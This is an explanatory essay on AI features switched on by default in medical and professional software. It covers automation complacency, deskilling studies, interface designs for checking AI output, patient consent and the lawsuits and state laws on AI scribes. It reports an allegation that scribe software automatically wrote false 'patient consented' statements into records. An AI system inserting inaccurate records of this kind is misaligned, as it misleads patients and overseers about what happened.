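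Testing is common and becoming more so, which supports the view that governance matters more than defaults. But about a third of hospitals with predictive AI did not test most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after introducing them. In 2024, 15 percent didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21 percent didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias, even though the survey went to the person who should know most about the hospital's IT.

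Hospitals that evaluate their predictive models more thoroughly may take longer to adopt generative AI. Among hospitals that tested most of their models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them, 40 percent already used generative AI and another 40 percent planned to within a year. Among those that did only one of these things, 61 percent already used it and 18 percent planned to. A high adoption rate could therefore partly reflect hospitals that skipped some checks.

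These testing rates are for predictive AI, and generative AI is harder to test. A hospital can test a model that predicts which patients will return by checking which ones did. A chart summary has no single right answer, so someone has to compare it with the chart and decide whether it left out anything important.

### How to separate preference from inertia

The most direct way to find out what customers want is to give them different defaults at random. Goldin and Reck (2018) show how to infer people's preferences from the results in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. The analysis focuses on people who went against their default, because they must have made a choice.

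In the example where 94 percent have the feature when it is on by default and 4 percent have it when it is off by default, 6 percent switched it off and 4 percent switched it on. So 4 in 10 of the people who made a choice wanted the feature, which is the 40 percent used in the model.

The method works only if defaults are assigned at random and nobody rejects a feature just because it is the default. Even then, it reveals only the preferences of people who would choose the same thing under either default. Extending the result to everyone requires the model's assumption that wanting a feature is unrelated to a tendency to keep default settings. Goldin and Reck found that this assumption failed for pensions, where the employees most affected by the default were more likely to want to enrol. Without this assumption, the example would show only that between 4 and 94 percent of people want the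 feature.

Vendors could avoid much of this difficulty by making everyone choose. A doctor opening the record system after an update, for example, would have to accept or refuse the AI summaries before any appeared. When Allcott and colleagues made people choose a search engine, only 1.2 percent of Google users switched to Bing. But when they paid another group of Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks, 33 percent of those who switched then chose to keep it. The fairest time to ask about an AI feature may therefore be after a few weeks of use, when the doctor knows what it does.

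Vendors already release features in stages, and their software can record who opens the settings, who switches a feature off and how often people use it when it is on. Publishing these figures separately for organisations, professionals and visits would be far more useful than counting the customers that have AI enabled.

No such experiment is possible for a feature without an off switch. Alder Street's vendor could accurately report that its fax sorter handled every fax at every clinic, but someone would have to ask the clinics to find out whether they wanted the sorter.

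## Whether professionals keep checking AI that is always there

Vendors' usage figures don't measure how carefully people read what the AI produces. A doctor at Alder Street who starts the scribe at every visit counts as a user whether she corrects each draft or signs it unread. The difference matters a lot to her patients because, once the AI is on, her reading is often the only thing that can keep its errors out of the medical record.

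### How complacency arises

As the AI improves, an hour of checking finds fewer errors. Suppose the doctor needs two minutes to check a drafted note properly. If one draft in ten contains an error, she finds one for every 20 minutes of checking. If one in a hundred does, finding one takes more than three hours. With patients waiting and so few errors to find, she will probably start to skim.

It can be sensible to read a tool's output less closely as the tool improves. This becomes complacency when a professional checks less than the remaining errors warrant, for example by skimming a medication list, where one wrong dose could do more harm than many clumsy sentences.

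The standard account of complacency comes from research on aviation and other automated systems. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained complacency as a matter of attention. It appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't get rid of it. On this account, even a diligent doctor can become complacent, because she gives her attention to the work that seems to need it, which rarely includes the AI's draft.

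According to the research behind *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, people also monitor automation more closely when its reliability varies and when it occasionally hands the task back to them. AI that is on by default in a health record or a tax package may well have steady reliability and never hand the task back, which is about the worst combination for keeping people alert.

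### What doctors did with wrong advice

Doctors can miss many errors in text that AI drafts for them. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and put errors in four of the drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

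The simulation shows that having a doctor review every message is a weak guarantee, but it was small and the doctors were not treating real patients. It also had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so it can't show whether the drafts made the doctors' replies worse.

Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically still made worse diagnoses when that output contained errors, according to a randomised trial in Pakistan (Qazi and colleagues, 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9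 percent for the other doctors. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, against 90.5 percent for the others.

Both groups had the AI, so the trial measured the harm of wrong advice compared with right advice. It can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. A tool that is wrong in half of all cases is also far less accurate than any a vendor could keep selling.

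The largest falls in accuracy come from radiology. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the share of mammograms inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent when the suggestion was wrong. The share for very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, but they still rated most of those mammograms incorrectly.

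Taib and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking to study what happens when an AI misses a cancer. Their ten readers worked for Britain's National Health Service and had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 to 39 percent in these cases. Their eyes also settled on the images less often and for less time, as an explanation based on attention would predict.

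This fall applies only to cancers the AI missed, so it does not show that AI halves the total number of cancers radiologists find. That total depends on how many cancers the AI misses. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* discusses this result alongside a study published in the same journal a week later, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. The same product could reduce radiologists' detection of the cancers it misses and still raise their overall detection rate.

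Doctors sometimes trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, when both came partly from the same image. Medical Economics describes a review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. One reason it gives is that people, especially highly trained experts, often distrust and override algorithms.

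Doctors may check AI more carefully when they have already formed their own opinion. A radiologist who has already read a scan can compare her conclusion with the AI's, while a doctor who opens a finished reply to a patient has to form her own view from the chart before she can disagree with it. If so, complacency is a bigger danger with AI that drafts than with AI that advises, and much of the AI that vendors switch on by default writes drafts.

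Asking professionals how well they check AI won't settle whether they keep checking it, because confidence is a poor guide. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 percent when it suggested the wrong one, but their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy. A clinic that surveyed its doctors could therefore get reassuring answers from doctors who were missing errors.

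These experiments tested health workers, and how far the results apply to lawyers and accountants depends on what a check involves. A lawyer can look up a case that the AI cites, and an accountant can compare an AI-sorted payment with the bank statement. Both checks give a definite answer, so people who make them should catch more errors than the doctors in Biro's simulation did. A contract summary that omits a clause is harder to check because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The lawyer can find the omission only by reading the contract, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

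### Whether the skill to check survives

Professionals can check AI only if they could do the work themselves. If they lose that ability, they also lose much of their power to refuse the AI, since a doctor who can no longer work well without it can't safely stop using it.

The best-known evidence that this happens comes from Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera, before and after their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths. The study covered only procedures done without the AI, 1,443 in all. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these procedures before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. HMP Global Learning Network reports that, given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

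The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. A heavier workload after the AI arrived could also have made doctors less thorough. In a reaction published by the British Science Media Centre, another expert noted that AI still finds more cancers overall. A patient whose clinic always uses the AI might reasonably not care how well the doctor would perform without it.

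*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a trial in Norway, found no loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away, and measured the share of procedures in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
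|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Judging by their rate afterwards, they seemed to keep part of the gain, but some of them did very few procedures in that phase, and the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each one. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

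The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish estimate is a 31 percent fall in odds, and the Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. A modest loss of skill would therefore fit both, though the studies counted different kinds of growth. The Norwegian doctors averaged only about 134 procedures each with the AI, and several years of constant use could have a different effect.

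AI may even help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists who had trained with or without AI, and reported that those who had trained with it later had better quality measures. With only six people, the result could easily reflect differences between them rather than the training. Still, it is a reason not to assume that help always weakens the skills of the person who gets it. AI that points at a growth shows the trainee what to look for, whereas an AI scribe that writes the whole note might teach a young doctor much less about writing one.

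### Advice on request or always on the screen

These experiments varied whether the AI was right, or whether people had it at all, but not whether it was on by default. To isolate the effect of default-on AI, researchers would have to give two similar groups of professionals the same tool with the same errors, showing its output automatically to one group and only on request to the other. They would then have to count the errors in all the finished work, including cases where nobody asked for help.

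*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) comes closest to testing this question. In its five experiments, 3,132 members of the public faced six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately used an AI model that got these questions wrong almost every time, so nobody could gain by trusting it. In the fourth experiment people could ask for the AI's answer, and in the fifth it appeared automatically.

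| Without payment for accuracy | AI on request | AI shown automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no AI | 32% | 35% |
| Declined to answer, with AI | 2% | 1% |
| Answered correctly, no AI | 28% | 27% |
| Answered correctly, with AI | 11% | 7% |

Automatic advice looks slightly worse, as correct answers fell 20 points against 17. But Marcoccia and colleagues did not assign people at random between the two experiments, and the three-point gap could be chance. Having the AI in any form had a much bigger effect. In an earlier experiment, which also asked how sure people were, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when people could consult an AI that was nearly always wrong.

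The two versions probably gave similar results because people who had to ask for advice nearly always did. They requested it on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, or 88 percent, so most of them saw the same wrong answers as the people who got advice automatically.

Professionals don't always use AI that they have to request. Vanderbilt's clinicians, who have to start the AI scribe themselves, used it for a fifth of their notes. About 70 percent of the doctors in the Pakistani trial consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. When professionals use an on-request tool in only some cases, fewer patients are exposed to its errors, but fewer benefit from it. This protection is limited, because wrong advice still lowered the scores of doctors in the Pakistani trial, who were free to ignore the AI.

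Some older experiments suggest that having to ask also makes people more careful with the answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which people followed wrong suggestions less often when they had to choose to see them. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that always showing people a second opinion on an AI's advice could make them less likely to follow the advice when it was right. Letting people ask for a second opinion instead reduced overreliance in some cases without that side effect.

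Professionals don't always use the output that AI produces automatically. At a large New York health system, AI drafted a reply to every patient message, and *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals used only 19.4 percent of the drafts. Many of the drafts were for messages that nobody answered. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' information before they see a specialist, the researchers could hardly tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's report. This is evidence that doctors didn't copy the reports wholesale, but it doesn't show how often they caught errors.

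*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of AI that decides when to offer help, raises the possibility that users start to put off their own judgement in the hope that help will come. Most participants liked getting help this way, and only a few asked for more control over it.

There is also a good argument for showing some advice automatically. People ask for help when they feel unsure, but the most dangerous mistakes are often the ones they feel sure about. A doctor who doesn't suspect that two drugs interact won't click a button to check, so the warning has to appear by itself. A draft diagnosis can wait until the doctor asks for it, because she already knows she needs a diagnosis and can form her own view first. A single switch for "AI features" would force a clinic to turn both on or both off.

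The comparison that would settle this part of the argument is still missing for professionals. Evidence from the public makes it doubtful that switching AI from automatic to on-request would help much if people then requested it every time. The change could matter a good deal for a tool that professionals would request only occasionally.

### When fewer catches still leave fewer errors

Outcomes can improve even as professionals grow more complacent about checking AI, if the AI's error rate falls enough to make up for the errors they miss. If *e* is the share of AI output that is wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that people catch, then the share of output that reaches the patient or client with an error is *e*(1 − *c*).

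Suppose an AI scribe gets 10 percent of notes wrong, and the doctors using it catch 80 percent of the errors. Out of 1,000 notes, 100 contain an error, the doctors fix 80, and 20 go into the record uncorrected. The vendor then improves the scribe until only 1 percent of notes are wrong, and the doctors relax and catch only 30 percent of the errors. Now ten notes contain an error, the doctors fix three, and seven go into the record uncorrected. Patients' records end up with about a third as many errors, even though the doctors catch a much smaller share of them.

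Even if the doctors stopped reading altogether, the better scribe would leave only ten errors, half as many as before. A tenfold improvement in the AI is more than complacency can undo, if every error does the same harm. A smaller improvement is not:

| AI wrong | Errors caught | Errors left per 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 1% | 30% | 7 |
| 1% | None | 10 |
| 5% | 30% | 35 |
| 10% | One third, as in Biro's simulation | 67 |

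With doctors who catch 30 percent of errors, the result reverses once the AI is wrong more than about 2.9 percent of the time. A scribe could easily exceed that rate without anyone noticing, because doctors base their trust on the errors they see. A doctor who catches few of them may conclude that a tool with a 5 percent error rate is nearly perfect. The same could happen if an update made a good tool worse, since doctors would keep reading its notes as they had before.

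The harm that errors cause matters as well as their number. Seven errors are worse than 20 if each does, on average, about three times as much damage. This could well happen, because improvements may remove the obvious mistakes first and leave the plausible ones. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors rated each error they found from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. A vendor that reported errors by severity would tell a clinic far more than one that reported a single accuracy figure. But the doctors in that pilot evaluated only 356 of 7,545 notes, which suggests that such figures take a lot of work to produce.

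A doctor who is thinking of refusing the AI may also need to compare it with her own typing rather than with the older scribe. If she gets five notes in 1,000 wrong when she writes them herself, the improved scribe, with seven wrong, is worse for her patients even though it is better than last year's version. The scribe would be better, even when she skims its notes, if she gets 30 wrong on her own.

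Checking can also introduce errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of decisions. They rejected correct advice in 20.8 percent of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. Even if every rejection of wrong advice led to the right answer, they would have made fewer mistakes by accepting all the advice. As the AI improves, a larger share of corrections will change something that was right. With the improved scribe, doctors who wrongly changed 1 percent of the good notes would add about ten errors per 1,000 notes while removing three.

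This arithmetic favours default-on AI only when its error rate is low and somebody has measured it. A feature that nobody sees, such as Alder Street's fax sorter, has a catch rate close to zero, so it needs to be much more accurate than a scribe to be equally safe.

### Changes to the screen

Designers have tried many ways to keep people checking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that it is hard to tell whether these designs work because people should follow good advice as well as reject bad advice. If a researcher counts only the wrong suggestions people accept, a design that makes everyone more suspicious looks successful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but didn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

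Some interfaces make people stop and think before they accept an AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such designs on people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts. People missed the fewest errors when the interface drew attention to the assumptions behind the plan, and the most when it asked "what if" questions. The difference was modest, and no other pair of designs differed reliably.

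Pauses also use up the time that the AI saves. A doctor with 20 visits a day who had to spend an extra minute on each draft would lose 20 minutes, nearly all of the saving in the Wisconsin trial. A clinic could avoid most of this loss by requiring a pause only for the parts of a note where an error could hurt a patient, such as drugs, doses and allergies.

Highlighting the passages that the AI rates as uncertain would let a reader spend her time where the errors are, but only if those ratings are accurate. If the highlighted passages contain six of the draft's ten errors and a doctor reads nothing else, she will miss the other four, which she might have caught without the highlighting.

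In two experiments, explaining the AI's suggestions did not clearly help people avoid its errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged teaching decisions with wrong AI suggestions. When they saw only the suggestion, tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the public 75.5 percent. Highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference. In an older experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians used a deliberately biased AI. Their accuracy was 61.7 percent with its predictions alone and 63.9 percent with explanations added, a difference that could be due to chance.

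Explanations may even backfire, because a highlighted area on a scan looks like evidence whether or not the AI has read it correctly. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three ways: alone, with AI, and with AI plus a heatmap of the areas its advice was based on. The researchers had secretly shifted 30 percent of the recommendations by one category, a small enough change to be plausible. The article reports that the heatmap could make an error more persuasive.

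Source links connect each sentence in a draft to the moment in the recording, or a legal claim to the judgment behind it. They address the cause of complacency by making each check quicker. If a link cut the time for checking a note from two minutes to 30 seconds, the doctor in the first example could find an error in the improved scribe's notes for every 50 minutes of checking instead of every 200. The experiments described here did not test links on their own, so the size of the benefit is a guess. Links also don't cover what the AI left out, and the faulty drafts in Biro's simulation included harmful omissions. In law, someone still has to read the linked case to know whether it supports the argument, because the link proves only that the case exists.

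A vendor could hide the AI's answer until the professional has entered her own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4, now several generations old. Doctors scored 75 percent with ordinary resources, 82 percent when the AI commented after they had answered, and 85 percent when the AI answered first. The overall difference between the last two scores could be due to chance, but doctors did better on final diagnoses and next steps when the AI answered first.

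This result counts against the view that independence is always safer. One likely reason for it is that the AI was given the doctors' answers before producing its own, and was influenced by them. In a sample of cases where the doctor had gone first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI had gone first. A fairer test would record the AI's answer before showing it the doctor's. Working with the AI also lowered doctors' scores on these decisions in 8 percent of the cases where they had answered first, and raised them in 36 percent.

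AI can help with steps of a problem without giving the answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy from 43.5 to 60.9 percent on questions the AI had got right but made little difference on those it had got wrong, which is a sign of overreliance. People who received help only with subtasks didn't show this sign, but they scored 35.8 percent on the questions the AI had got right, lower than people with no help.

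Marcoccia and colleagues paid some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people who got automatic advice, this incentive raised correct answers from 7 to 14 percent, still about half the rate of people without AI. Professionals have more at stake because they can face complaints and lawsuits, but these come months later, if at all, and a doctor skimming her twentieth note of the day may not be thinking about them.

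An organisation can measure checking directly by slipping known errors into drafts and counting how many its staff catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. The organisation then doesn't have to guess how complacent its staff are, and the staff have errors to find, which makes checking worthwhile again. An old remedy from research on automation is to occasionally hand the whole task back to the person, which also keeps them in practice.

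A planted false allergy that a doctor misses must never stay in a patient's record, so the software would have to remove every planted error before saving the note. Staff may also resent being tested. A small practice would learn little from its own results. If Alder Street's three doctors saw five planted errors each and caught five of the 15, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 58 percent. The vendor, with thousands of clinics on one system, could measure the catch rate precisely and compare automatic drafts with on-request ones at the same time.

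Changing the screen doesn't help people check AI that never appears on it. To check the fax sorter, the practice manager would have to open a sample of sorted faxes and see whether each was filed in the right place. If the sorter misfiled 1 percent of faxes and she checked 50 a month, she would find no errors in about six months out of ten. She would need to add up a year of results before she could tell a good sorter from a bad one.

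## What patients and clients are told, and whether they can say no

Even if Alder Street's manager sampled enough faxes to be sure the sorter worked, the patients whose letters it reads still wouldn't know it was being used. Checking protects people from the AI's errors but gives them no say in whether a doctor, lawyer or accountant uses AI on their case.

Informed consent can give patients and clients a say in whether AI is used. It has four parts: the professional tells the person what is proposed (disclosure), the person grasps it (understanding), nobody pressures them to agree (voluntariness), and they can get the service another way if they refuse (a real alternative).

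### Consent to AI that the professional didn't choose

Professionals can get valid consent for a tool they didn't choose. Hospital doctors rarely pick the scanner, but they can explain the scan, and the patient can decline it. To get that consent, professionals have to know that the tool is in use, know roughly what it does, and be able to work without it.

Disclosure is the easiest part to lose, because professionals can't tell patients or clients about AI they don't know they're using. Alder Street's doctors know about the scribe because they start it themselves. They know about the fax sorter only if the manager told them, and the manager knows only if the vendor's notice arrived and somebody read it. A sign saying that the clinic uses AI would stay true whatever the vendor switched on next, but a sign that general would give patients very little they could act on.

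To understand what they are agreeing to, patients need facts that the vendor holds. A patient deciding whether to accept a scribe might reasonably ask where the recording goes, who can listen to it, how long the company keeps it and whether the company trains its AI on it. A clinic that bought its scribe separately could ask the vendor these questions before signing, but a doctor who found the scribe in an update may have only the vendor's marketing page to rely on.

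Patients and clients can find it hard to refuse AI freely even when the professional chose to use it. A patient may agree because the person asking is about to examine them and they don't want to seem difficult. If the AI is on by default and the doctor can't turn it off, asking for permission only informs the patient that it is in use, because the doctor can't act on a refusal.

Whether a patient can refuse depends on the feature. Alder Street can honour a refusal of the scribe but not of the fax sorter. Chart summaries fall in between, because the doctor can ignore a summary but the software may already have read the chart. If a clinic couldn't act on a refusal, it should tell patients plainly that it uses AI for that task rather than ask for their consent.

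### How clinics ask about scribes

Consent should work best for the ambient scribe, since the patient is in the room when it starts. CTRC's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026), written for California's doctors, sets a fairly high standard. The doctor should ask aloud at every visit, get an explicit yes and document it in the record. A sign on the wall isn't enough, and neither is compliance with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Patients must be able to opt out.

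Some health systems do more than this. UC San Diego Health asks for written consent every year and verbal consent as well, according to Briefly's *Does AI belong in the exam room*, a summary of local reporting. Abridge, the company whose scribe is involved in most of the disputes, publishes a script that clinicians can read to patients.

Others seem to do much less. Medical Daily's *AI Scribes Are Now Recording Millions of Doctor Visits* (2026) describes a Medscape investigation that found widespread failures to get consent. Consent matters even more in mental health care, because a patient who suspects a recording may leave out what they came to talk about. Kaiser Permanente's rollout of Abridge included its mental health clinicians, and The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports privacy concerns among patients and practitioners.

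A clinic could learn a lot by counting how often each doctor's patients decline. If one doctor's patients refuse in 8 percent of visits and a colleague's never do, the colleague probably isn't really asking, though they may be unusually reassuring.

### The lawsuits over recorded visits

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in November 2025, saying that an app had recorded his July appointment at a San Diego clinic and that he learned of it from reading his notes afterwards. He alleges that Sharp began using the app, Abridge, in April without telling patients or letting them opt out, and that the audio went to Abridge's servers, where its employees could review it. He says that when he complained, the clinic apologised and told him the file might stay on the servers for about a month (De Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient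 consent*).

The lawsuit's most troubling allegation is that Abridge automatically inserted statements into the notes that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when no such conversation took place. If that is true, these statements can't show that a patient consented, because the software adds them whether or not anyone asked. CTRC's advice to document consent in the chart works only if the doctor writes the statement or has to take some action to add it.

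Sharp hasn't publicly answered the allegations, citing the pending litigation, and no court has ruled on whether they are true. The case was still open when patients sued two more California health systems in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. The suit against Sharp claims that state law allows $5,000 per violation, according to a local report reprinted by ArcaMax, and estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At one violation per patient, the total would exceed $500 million.

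The claim rests mainly on California's recording law, which generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it (Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). Saucedo's lawyers argue that capturing the audio and sending it outside the organisation breaks this law even if no human listens (Fisher Phillips' *New class action targets healthcare AI recordings*).

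Similar suits have followed:

- In April 2026, three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court. Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that the providers recorded visits without "meaningful, informed consent". The law firm Alston & Bird warns that complying with HIPAA is not a complete defence, and that clinics also need to tell anyone who comes in with the patient.
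- In November 2026, patients in Pennsylvania brought a case under that state's wiretapping law, reported by O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*.
- The same month, Van Alstin, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, described a case against Dayton Children's in Ohio. A parent says nobody mentioned the AI, and alleges that Abridge used the recordings to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

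All of these health systems chose to use Abridge, so the lawsuits don't involve AI that a vendor switched on by default. They are still a bad sign for default-on scribes. Sharp had to plan a rollout, and its vendor publishes a consent script, yet the patients say nobody asked for their consent. A three-doctor clinic that received its scribe in a software update would have had less reason to plan.

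Patients who sue face obstacles. According to Maatman, Riley and colleagues, California's Supreme Court ruled in May 2026 that injury under the state's medical confidentiality law depends on whether a company exposed the information to a substantial risk of unauthorised use or access. Patients whose main complaint is that nobody asked their permission are probably better off suing under the recording law.

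Patients may also struggle to check what the scribe wrote. A Washington state judge held that a patient had no right to the audio of a visit, comparing the recording to a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. A patient in Saucedo's position might need that audio to show that no consent conversation took place.

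Recording laws protect patients from AI that records them, but not from AI that summarizes charts or sorts faxes. Patients therefore have the strongest legal right to refuse recording, which is also the AI feature they were most likely to notice without being told.

### What state laws require

In the first half of 2026, American state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care, and 29 of them became law in 20 states, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

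Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (California Legislature, 2024), if a clinic uses generative AI to write to a patient about their health, the message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The rule doesn't cover scheduling or billing messages. The clinic also needn't disclose the AI if a licensed provider read and reviewed the message, a large exception that amendments added, according to the Medical Board of California (2024).

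The exception sensibly rewards clinics for having someone read the message, and a doctor who has properly reviewed a letter can reasonably send it as their own. But the law doesn't define how careful the review must be, so the faulty drafts that doctors missed in Biro's simulation could all have gone out in California with no mention of AI. A post on LexBlog raises the same concern, that review could become a formality and the exception could give patients a false sense of security. The law wouldn't apply to any of Alder Street's three features anyway, because none of them writes to patients.

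*S.B. No. 1188*, one of two relevant Texas laws, has required practitioners since September 2025 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on the patient's record. Practitioners must also review the records that the AI creates. The law seems to cover the version of athenahealth's patient visit in which AI suggests diagnoses.

The other Texas law, part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), is much broader. Since January 2026, providers have had to tell patients about any AI system used "in relation to health care service or treatment", no later than the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Read literally, this could include a fax sorter. But patients learn very little from the required statement that they are "interacting with an artificial intelligence system", which describes a chatbot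 better than a fax sorter. Providers may give the statement through a link to a web page. Pierce (2025), in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, written for the Texas Medical Association, tells doctors that they need to know how vendors use the data their AI tools collect.

Patients can't sue under this law; only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A provider avoids a penalty if it fixes the problem within 60 days of a warning, documents the fix and changes its policies. This helps a clinic that didn't notice an update had turned on AI, but it also lets a clinic wait for a warning before checking whether it complies.

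As first drafted, a Louisiana bill let patients refuse AI transcription of their visits. Clinicians needed a patient's spoken agreement before using the AI, and had to work without it if the patient didn't agree. The final version, in force since August 2026, only requires clinicians to tell the patient aloud, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters*. The law firm advises clinics to decide in advance what they will do when someone objects.

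Rhode Island went further in June with a law under which patients must be told about AI that documents their visit and can opt out of it, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026). According to JUCM, this is the first state law aimed specifically at ambient scribes. One of the sponsors, a nurse practitioner, praised the scribes and said patients want as much transparency as possible. In Maine, mental health professionals need consent before using AI to record a session, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

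| Law | What it covers | Must someone tell the patient? | Does it let the patient refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, recording law | Recording a confidential conversation | Yes | Yes |
| California, AB 3030 | AI-written messages about health that no licensed provider reviewed | Yes | No |
| Texas, both laws | AI used for diagnosis, or in relation to care | Yes | No |
| Louisiana | Recording for AI transcription | Yes, aloud | No |
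| Rhode Island | AI that documents visits | Yes | Yes |
| Maine | AI recording in mental health care | Yes | Yes |

### Ploug and Holm's right to refuse

All the laws in the table that let patients refuse are about recording or documenting a visit. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), Ploug and Holm go further, arguing on three grounds that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning altogether.

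Patients often work out what they want by talking to a doctor, who then helps them act on it. They could lose some of that help if AI plans the treatment, which gives them a reason to refuse to have AI plan it.

One reply to Ploug and Holm is that a doctor can use AI and still discuss the patient's priorities. If the software proposes three treatments for back pain, the doctor can ask whether the patient cares more about avoiding surgery or getting back to work quickly. This suggests that patients have a right to that discussion but not a right to be free of AI. Ploug and Holm's view is stronger if the AI's list influences which treatments the doctor mentions, which the experiments on wrong advice make plausible.

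Another reason is that an AI system may work less well for some groups of patients. If nobody can explain how it reached its answer, a patient can't tell whether they are one of the people it fails.

Doctors are biased too, and can't always explain their judgements, and for some patients the AI will be fairer. But a patient who distrusts one doctor can see another, whose biases are probably different. If both doctors use the same incumbent platform, its AI could make the same mistake both times.

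The last ground for refusing AI is its effect on society. Patients may rationally worry about AI's long-term effects on health care, such as doctors losing their skills, and may not want to contribute to them.

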